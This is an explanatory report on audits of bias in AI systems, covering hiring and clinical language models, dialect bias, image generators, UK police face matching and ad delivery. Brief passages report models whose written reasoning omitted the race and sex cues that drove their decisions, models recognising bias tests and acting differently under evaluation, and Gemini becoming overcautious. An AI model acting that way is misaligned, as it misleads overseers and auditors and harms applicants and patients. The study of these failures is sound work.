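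Later work suggests that labels do not explain all of these disparities. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested newer deep networks that learn from X-rays and the accompanying reports, without a separate label for each disease. Across five collections from around the world, the networks missed disease in disadvantaged groups more consistently than board-certified radiologists did, and the rates were higher still for groups such as Black women. Comparing the networks with radiologists is more useful than only checking whether error rates are equal across groups, because a hospital's alternative to a biased network is a radiologist who also makes mistakes. These were research models, not clinical products, so a hospital would have to test its own software on its own patients, using diagnoses that do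 not depend on the same reports.

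## Controlled experiments on language and image models

A job application has no correct score to check a system's output against, unlike a recording, which has a correct transcript. Researchers who study hiring software and chatbots therefore mostly ask whether the output would change if the person seemed to belong to another group. In a paired test, they give a system two inputs that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outputs. The language models and image generators in these experiments are all deep networks, though their makers often disclose little else about them.

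### Matched CVs

The method comes from research on human employers. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Names common among white Americans drew 50% more callbacks than names common among Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) puts the gap at about 3.2 percentage points. Patrick Kline and colleagues later sent some 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate in that study by 2.1 percentage points, while *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

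Comparing real applicants can't isolate the effect of a name, because people with different names also differ in schooling, work history and much else. In a paired test the researcher assigns the name, so nothing else in the application varies with it:

effect of the name = average of (output with name A − output with name B)

An employer who received the same CV under two names would notice, so field studies have to vary the CVs or compare different employers. A language model can process each version in a separate request, with no record of the other, so the researcher sees both outcomes for the same application. A difference between them is strong evidence that changing the name caused the model's output to change under that particular prompt.

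Models can also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which a clinical system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeats of an identical prompt. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. So if 10% of a model's answers change when the patient's sex is changed, random variation alone may explain the difference.

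But random changes should go in both directions about equally, so a lopsided pattern suggests something other than chance. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. It advanced only the white candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. If those 1,396 differences were random, each group would have been favored in about 698 pairs, give or take about 40. The gap in callback rates is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as Kline's team found among human recruiters.

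### Hiring tests from 2024 to 2026

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the stage at which software searches CVs for the best matches to a job. They used three models built on the open model Mistral 7B, each of which turns a whole document into a list of numbers. They added names to 554 CVs, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and kept the closest tenth for each job. For each of the 27 combinations of model and occupation, they tested whether the selected CVs were evenly divided between groups.

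White names were significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names were ahead in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names were ahead of Black men's every time. These percentages measure how often a gap was detectable, not how large it was, so they can't be compared with a callback gap of two percentage points.

The results also depended heavily on how common the names were. To mirror the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black names. When the names were equally common, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The second comparison better separates the effect of race from that of rarity. But if Black applicants do have rarer names, a system that marks down rare names will still disadvantage them, with rarity acting as a proxy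 for race.

Tests of newer chat models have mostly found small gaps, often in favour of the groups that human employers disadvantage. Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and told 14 models to act as a hiring manager, answering "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a telephone interview. The table shows the results for five of the models. A positive number means white or male candidates got more callbacks.

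| Model | White minus Black, points | Men minus women, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.1 | +0.1 |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points, in a small Llama model from Meta. Of the 12 newer models tested on sex, ten favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one older model, so the paper alone is weak evidence for a general trend.

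Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps between demographic groups when they made a hiring task more realistic. They used real CVs from information technology and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the details were Meta's, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same CV. For the open model Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Across the experiments, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

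The researchers suspected that phrases about diversity on Meta's page were responsible, but removing them made little difference. Asking three commercial models to reason before answering did eliminate the gap, until the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. It then returned. The written reasoning was no help in detecting it. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 CVs depending on the candidate's apparent group, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex. (The paper goes on to test a repair inside the network.)

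Preferring Black or female candidates is a harmful error. US employment law also protects white and male applicants, and an employer who bought such a system to treat people equally would not achieve that.

The strongest grounds for scepticism come from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The researchers sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four candidates at a time. Making 36 comparisons at the usual 5% standard would be expected to produce about two false alarms. After the researchers corrected for this, none of the 36 gaps was statistically significant. Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', a difference too small to distinguish firmly from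 zero. Being first in the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any effect of race the researchers measured.

A null result means little unless the test could have detected an effect, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the triage rankings. Their method recovered the larger ones but was less reliable for disparities as small as those in dispute. They could rule out a ranking penalty as small as 0.067 places for hiring, but not for lending or triage.

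### Why the tests disagree on direction

The direction of gender bias depends partly on the task. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) describes an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 in which the models preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave them lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time. Keita and colleagues also found a salary gap in men's favour. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and had five models, mostly older ones, estimate what each candidate should earn. The average estimate for the male version was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, depending on the model and on whether the prompt described a regular or senior recruiter. An employer could therefore use a model that selects more women for interviews and recommends paying them less.

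The salary experiment is harder to interpret because the male and female versions differed in more than the name. Male versions included words such as "decisive", and female versions included words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

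Lukk tested how the question's format affected 14 models' judgments of invented appeals for charitable aid. When the models rated appeals one at a time, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants on a five-point scale. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than white claimants. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their study to detect the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage, but did not find it. Lukk's result may therefore be specific to the charity appeals. However, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, and they concede that forcing a strict order might produce some of the effect.

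The prompt and the model matter too, as the experiments with company details and the table of callback gaps show. After a chat model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of good and bad answers. Gao and colleagues suspect that this later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model with and without that step.

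Names are also an imperfect signal of race because, as Keita and colleagues note, they convey education, income and citizenship too. If a model scores "Lakisha" lower than "Emily", it may be responding to an association with poverty. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a pilot test of AI systems that take actions instead of just answering, warns that its Hispanic names do not isolate race. Using many names per group prevents one odd name from deciding the result, but it does not remove associations that the whole group of names shares. Whether a model responds to race or to something associated with it may not matter to the applicant, who loses the interview either way, but it matters to a developer looking for the cause, and perhaps to a court deciding between direct and indirect discrimination.

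A model may also treat all named applicants differently from anonymous ones. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with a version that had no name. One Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name, which a comparison of only the named groups could have missed.

### Judging people by their dialect

Race can also show in how someone writes. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which uses "be" for habitual actions, for example. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) borrows a technique from linguistics in which people judge a speaker after hearing the same message in two varieties of a language. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English,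 and a separate set of unmatched tweets in both varieties. They inserted each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability that the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

The experiments covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys going back to 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. In prompts where the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for the dialect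 and 22.8% for standard English.

When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". A comparison with GPT-3 suggests that this resulted from OpenAI's further training of GPT-3.5 on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the open descriptions improved from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5, while the adjectives linked to the dialect changed little, from −1.15 to −1.03. The people giving feedback can easily spot an insult to a named group, but a lower estimate of someone who writes "ain't" doesn't look like racism to them unless they see both versions of the text.

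Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were simply reacting badly to unusual English. They tried other dialects, including Appalachian English, and text with random errors, but neither explained the whole effect. The mock trials are a weaker part of the study, since no court would decide a case on a single tweet, and we can infer little from the rates about what a model would do with a real case file.

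The models in that study are now old, but Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found the same pattern in 19 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 15 personal introductions and 20 messages in both varieties and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. The share of "yes" answers was lower for the dialect by 77 percentage points on whether the text was professional, 31 on whether the writer was hireable and 18 on whether the writer was intelligent. The gap in professionalism is the weakest evidence of bias, because many people would use "professional" to mean "in standard English". The gap in intelligence is harder to excuse, because both versions of each text had the same content, yet 16 of the 19 models rated writers of the dialect as less intelligent on average.

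Törnberg also ran a test with names, in which every model rated Black candidates as more hireable than white ones, by 3 points on average. An employer who checked a model only by swapping names could conclude that it slightly favours Black applicants, even though it would strongly penalise those who write in African American English.

Dialect bias also depends on how researchers present the texts. Kondapally and Smerdon (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found more bias when a model compared the two varieties directly than when it assessed each alone. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, whereas Hofmann's team got polite answers when they named the racial group. Scarce training data may contribute to the bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents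 in major collections of training text, partly because filters meant to remove bad text disproportionately remove the dialect.

### Changing the patient

In a paired test in medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues took 1,000 emergency cases and gave each one 32 different social backgrounds while keeping the symptoms the same. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), nine language models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ patients, they recommended such an assessment six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

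Some differences in treatment are justified because some diseases are more common in one sex or at certain ages. For example, a doctor should consider pregnancy when a young woman has abdominal pain. But the differences that Omar and colleagues found had no such support in clinical reasoning or guidelines. They also show that too much care can harm a group, just as too little can, since an unnecessary procedure carries risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can be insulting.

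Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o, and worse results on several measures. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that bias varied by task and model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication.

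Researchers had a particular reason to expect bias in pain treatment, because doctors in the United States undertreat the pain of racial and ethnic minorities. In one study, half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors believed falsehoods about biological differences between Black and white people. Early tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found differences in treatment between groups. Young and Matthews tested 17 newer models on 56 written cases, with patients of four races and two sexes. Some prompts stated the patient's race and sex, and others gave only a name. In their main experiment, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and every gap in estimated pain was smaller than one point on a scale from 0 to 10.

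That is good evidence of equal pain ratings in these cases, but weaker evidence about opioids. A smaller experiment with four models could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in recommendations of strong opioids. For the same reference patient, a white man, the share of answers that gave the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% depending on the model and its settings. A hospital's choice of model could therefore affect a patient's treatment far more than the patient's race would.

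Omar's results need not conflict with the pain study's, because they came from tests of different models, decisions and traits. Young and Matthews cite another study of emergency triage in which models changed patients' priority in harmful ways in response to a history of homelessness, mental illness or drug use, but not in response to race, language or insurance. Developers may have paid most attention to the traits that outsiders test most often.

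### Associations without decisions

A model may pass paired tests on decisions and still carry stereotypes. Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested chatbots for these stereotypes in a preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), and then in a 2025 article. They adapted the psychological test that Caliskan and colleagues had adapted to word embeddings. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a prompt that gives the model two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". The model has to pair each word with a name.

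The score adds the share of John's words that fit the stereotype of men to the share of Sara's words that fit the stereotype of women, and subtracts 1:

bias = stereotypical share for John + stereotypical share for Sara − 1

Suppose the list has eight words about work and eight about home. If the model gives John seven of the work words and one of the home words, and gives Sara the rest, the score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. Random pairing gives about 0, and completely stereotyped pairing gives 1. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found widespread bias in models that had passed tests with direct questions about prejudice.

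The prompt makes the model choose a name for "kitchen", though, and no name is correct. A person taking the test might follow the stereotype because that seemed to be the point of the exercise. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that psychologists have long disputed what the human version measures, and reports that letting models reason before they answer selectively reduces the bias. In *Could you be wrong*, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its associations when asked whether its answer could be mistaken.

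The more serious objection is that association scores may not predict decisions. Bai and colleagues anticipated this with a second test, in which the model chose between two people, and found that associations correlated with those choices. Lukk reports their view that comparisons predict a model's decisions better than separate assessments do. But in Törnberg's experiment with names, the trait ratings would have predicted the wrong direction for hireability. Eighteen of 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, and 18 rated them as more aggressive, yet all 19 rated them as more hireable. Association scores are a reasonable measure of representational harm, for instance in a model that writes stories, but a poor substitute for testing the decision an employer cares about.

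### Pictures of judges and soldiers

Researchers can study stereotypes in an image generator by requesting the same occupation hundreds of times and counting who appears. In 2023, journalists at Bloomberg generated more than 5,000 images this way with Stable Diffusion. About 3% of the judges looked like women, although women made up 34% of American judges. *Stable Bias*, a paper published the same year by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, compared two versions of Stable Diffusion with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and found that all three over-represented white people and men. The people in such images don't exist, so the counts depend on how viewers or software classify their appearance.

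Google tried to avoid this problem in its Gemini chatbot and overcorrected. In February 2024, users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and requests for America's founding fathers produced similar errors. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the system had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The feature returned in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first only for paying customers.

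Varying the people in pictures of "a judge" is defensible because the request leaves their appearance open, whereas a request for a historical army does not. Google mistakenly applied the same correction to both, and a test that measured only the images' diversity would have given the results a high score.

Later systems still produced the old stereotypes. In March 2025, *Wired* examined 250 videos generated by OpenAI's Sora and found no women among the pilots and only women among the flight attendants. Such counts soon go out of date because companies replace these models quickly.

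### What a changed name cannot reveal

Swapping names leaves every other proxy in place, so a network that penalises career gaps can pass the test. Suppose it ignores names but invites 20% of applicants with unbroken careers and 5% of those with a gap. If 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants have a gap, the network will invite 14% of women and 18.5% of men, an impact ratio of 0.76.

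Researchers can also change other details. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college or a mostly white one of similar standing. Models favoured the candidates from Black colleges. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs with subtle cultural markers, and the models ranked eight demographic groups in a broadly similar order. But researchers can test only the proxies they think of. Few people would think to swap words like "volunteered" and "competed", yet Wilson and Caliskan cite evidence that words like "volunteered" are more common in women's CVs and words like "competed" in men's.

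Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for. The models described it as a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. They had ranked all the candidates equally, but this does not prove that they were hiding a preference. Equal ranks are the sensible answer for identical applications, and the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby.

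In Lukk's experiment, models had to divide $10,000 among people asking for help. When the appeals were identical except for the names, most models split the money equally, and the average gap between white and other claimants was $36. The gap was $121 when the appeals also described different situations, which disguised the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced their bias towards their own values. That experiment did not concern race or sex, but it suggests that an obvious test can make a model look better than it is. When the test is disguised, however, the applications no longer match, so the researcher has to balance their differences across many prompts.

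Most of these experiments also use general-purpose models with prompts that the researchers wrote. An employer may instead buy a finished product, such as the screening software at issue in the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, and set its own criteria and threshold. A recruiter may then follow or overrule the software's advice. A two-point gap in a model's answers could grow or disappear at that stage. Finding out which requires the employer's records of the applicants, their scores and the hiring decisions.

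## Records and inspections of systems in use

A controlled test shows how a system handles inputs that a researcher chose, but not which threshold a customer set, whose faces or applications went in, or what staff did with the output. Employers rarely publish records that would show these details for hiring software. Internal documents, inspections, freedom of information requests and tests by outsiders have revealed more about police face recognition in Britain and about online advertising.

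### The threshold on the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, photographs of people police have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the National Physical Laboratory's tests, forces search these images about 25,000 times a month. They use Cognitec's face-matching software, which at some settings returned far more false candidates for Black women than for white people in those tests.

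Officials had some warning of this for years. The Home Office upgraded the matcher in 2021, and in tests in 2022 it made seven times as many correct matches as before. But Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that in the same tests it also produced more false positives for women than for men and performed unevenly across racial groups.

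In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review by the laboratory that the matcher was more likely to suggest wrong people when the picture showed a woman, a Black person or someone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to council documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold. The council also acknowledged in the documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender.

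At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. Whether the police lost anything of value depends on how many of the missing candidates were the right person, and the two percentages cannot settle that. Here are two invented sets of figures for 1,000 searches, both of which fit them:

| | Mostly sharp pictures | Mostly poor pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People searched for who are on file | 150 | 500 |
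| Low threshold: right person returned | 150 | 450 |
| Low threshold: only wrong people returned | 410 | 110 |
| High threshold: right person returned | 140 | 135 |
| High threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 5 |

With sharp pictures, the police lose 10 correct leads at the higher threshold and avoid 410 searches that point only to the wrong people. With poor pictures, they lose 315 correct leads. The laboratory's results resemble the first column, but its photographs were mostly sharp. Checking a sample of the lost candidates would have shown which column was more accurate.

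Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He is right if the first column is roughly accurate. If the second is, the forces had a stronger argument than convenience, because some of the lost leads would have concerned serious crimes. Even then, they were placing most of the risk on women, young people and ethnic minorities.

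The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had heard about it only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

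### A secret setting

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the threshold that forces now use. The Home Office's *Police* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that one chief constable sets it for all forces, balancing equal treatment against the need to find true matches, and that the Home Office issues no guidance on it.

In December 2025, the Home Office stated that at the setting police used, the matcher would find the right person in over 99% of searches for someone on file. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the matcher reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the rate of false candidates differed widely between groups. If the Home Office was referring to those tests, police were probably using a threshold in that range.

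The laboratory's ratios still don't describe the real database, which is about a hundred times as large as the test version and has a different mix of people. If custody images follow the arrest figures for 2020 to 2022 that the laboratory cites, the police hold roughly 190,000 images of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many as in the test. At a given threshold, false candidates are therefore likely to be more common for everyone than in the laboratory, but the ratio between the rates for Black and white people is likely to be smaller. Only a test on the real database, or a check of what happened after real searches, could measure that ratio.

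### Which matcher the police use now

In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a replacement. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) names it as the Idemia matcher, whose error rates were far more even in the laboratory's tests. Police were to try it early in 2026, but in March the minister told Parliament that the trial would happen "in the coming months". On 4 November, the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that forces could start adopting a new algorithm for searching stored images "from next year". Forces are therefore almost certainly still using Cognitec's algorithm, more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

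Upgrading the software may have been a simpler repair. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the tested version, 5.5, dates from 2020 and that Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. Cognitec, which has an interest in defending its product, told the trade publication that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias. NIST's tests partly support this claim. The false match rate for West African women over 65, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with the algorithm Cognitec submitted in 2018 to 0.5% with the one it submitted in 2024. According to Cognitec, the 2024 algorithm falls between versions 5.5 and 5.9 in accuracy and bias.

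### What the inspectors found

When it published the test results, the Home Office asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, to examine how forces search stored images. The inspectors reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, says they recorded 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the threshold change in 2024, so a strict threshold probably did not apply to most searches, though the two figures may not cover the same databases.

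The inspection's main new findings were about what officers do after a search. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the *Guardian*'s account, some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, meaning a lead to follow up, and some made too few further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. These findings contradicted the Home Office's statement in December 2025 that investigators "always" look for other evidence before they act on a match. The inspectors also confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

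Two other findings concern the images in the system. Some users submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, unlike the good photographs used in the laboratory. Forces had also kept custody images that they should have deleted. This is an old problem. Computer Weekly reports that a former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales estimated in 2023 that the database held "probably several million" unlawfully kept images. Because a false candidate is always somebody on file, the people in those images face a risk of becoming suspects that they should not face.

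The ICO's audits found similar weaknesses in governance. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Audits can only assess what a force is doing at the time. Essex Police had already paused its live face recognition when the auditors arrived, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

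Sky News' *Facial recognition to be 'rolled out' across UK* (2026) reports that the pause was made because a study had found the Essex system significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than people of other ethnicities. False alerts were extremely rare, so the disparity posed little risk to innocent passers-by, but it made a wanted Black person more likely to be caught than an equally wanted white person. The force said in March that an update to the algorithm had fixed the problem.

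### The case for the police

The police and the Home Office defend the technology on three grounds. The first is human review, in which a trained operator checks the candidates and an investigating officer then checks them again. These checks almost certainly stop many errors, and the inspectors found inappropriate action in only a few cases. But their findings show that the officer's check sometimes fails, and neither the police nor the inspectors have published how many false candidates the operator removes.

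The second ground is that face recognition solves crimes. The Home Office reports that fixed live cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including people wanted for rape and kidnap. It also reports that recorded crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people, but the announcement doesn't compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras, so the fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras prevent offences.

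Live facial recognition systems raise few false alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras in 2024–25 were correct and that they led to 962 arrests. It gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%, which is the ten errors divided by the more than three million faces scanned. This rate measures the risk to a passer-by. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the error rate among alerts, which is 0.5%.

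This is strong evidence that live recognition seldom flags the wrong person, although ten errors are too few for a reliable comparison between groups. We can infer little from it about the Police National Database, because live systems use different software and compare passers-by with a far shorter list. Someone misidentified by a live camera can also prove their identity to an officer on the spot, so officers usually discover the mistake within minutes. A database search may wrongly suggest someone who lives in another city, and investigators will find that mistake only if they look for it.

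### Who gets scanned

Officers can use a face matcher unequally even if its error rates are the same for every group, because they decide whose faces to submit. The National Physical Laboratory found that this choice can affect fairness more than bias in the algorithm does.

South Wales Police officers, for example, can photograph someone with a phone and compare the picture with custody images and other databases. They use NEC's face matcher NeoFace, whose detailed design is not public. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the force's figures for 2025 through a freedom of information request. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), again summarising the *Guardian*, reports that officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the local population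 and 11% of the people arrested there.

Relative to population, a person from an ethnic minority was about four times as likely to be scanned as a white person:

(24 ÷ 7) ÷ (76 ÷ 93) ≈ 4.2

If the matcher wrongly identified one in every hundred people it scanned, whatever their ethnicity, residents from ethnic minorities would still be about four times as likely to be falsely matched. They would also be four times as likely to be stopped and photographed, which is a burden even when the matcher is right.

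Comparing scans with arrests reduces the ratio to about 2.6. Chance does not plausibly explain the remaining gap, since officers scanned about 65 people from ethnic minorities, while 11% of the 271 people scanned, matching the minority share of arrests, would be about 30. However, neither comparison proves that officers discriminated. The population figure covers the whole force area, and officers may scan mostly in places such as central Cardiff, where more people from ethnic minorities live. The comparison with arrests may instead understate the disparity, because if officers already arrest people from minorities too readily, a fair scanning policy should produce a share lower than 11%. About one scan in ten concerned a suspected missing person, so some of the people scanned may have benefited.

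The force acknowledged that the figures raise concerns about disproportionality, but stressed that they were small and that each scan depended on its circumstances. The numbers may grow, as Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers are now trying out handheld scanning in London. The Home Office has said it has no plans for a national roll-out, although Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* found records of several discussions about one between the department and forces.

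### How advertisements reach different groups

In online advertising, software mostly determines who sees each advertisement. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues studied this in *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019) by buying advertisements on Facebook. They advertised eleven kinds of job with the same budget and target audience, so any difference in who saw the advertisements had to arise after the advertiser's decisions. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies. The racial make-up of the audience also varied between housing advertisements with identical targeting.

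Facebook reported viewers' sex and location to advertisers but not their race, so the researchers used public voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, and used the location of each view to infer the viewer's race. They then swapped the regions and repeated the test to make sure they were not measuring a difference between places.

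The skew comes from the way Facebook, whose owner is now called Meta, decides which advertisement to show. Each time a person opens the site, advertisers compete in an automatic auction. In simplified form, an advertisement's value in the auction is

value = advertiser's bid × predicted chance that this person responds + a score for quality

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click for a lumber job, and a model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, showing the advertisement to a man is worth 3 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 2 cents. If the competing advertisements are all worth 2.5 cents, the employer's advertisement wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. As in the kitchen photographs, choosing the highest score turns a moderate difference into a total one. Real competitors' bids vary, so the skew is smaller in practice.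 A cheap campaign will also reach mostly men if other advertisers pay more to reach women, even if both sexes are equally interested.

The predictions could have been based only on how people had responded to the advertisement so far. To test this, Ali and colleagues made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that a person saw a blank square but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered these advertisements with nearly the same skew as the visible ones. Viewers could not react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have analysed the images and predicted who would be interested. Meta has since published designs for deep networks that rank content and advertisements, but it did not disclose the exact system the researchers tested.

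*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested the defence that such delivery sends each job to the people most likely to be qualified. It paired jobs that need the same qualifications but whose current workforces differ by sex, such as delivery driving for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook still skewed delivery in line with the existing workforces. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, so the skew does not seem to be an unavoidable result of selling job advertisements online.

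In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the US Justice Department accused it of discrimination in housing advertising. Meta agreed to stop offering a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and to build the Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing advertisement, this system compares their sex and estimated race with those of everyone the advertiser was willing to reach, and adjusts bids to bring the two closer. The system estimates race from surnames and postal codes. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the difference to 10% or less for sex in 91.7% of advertisements with more than 300 views, and for race in 81.0% of them. It later extended the system to job and credit advertisements in the United States.

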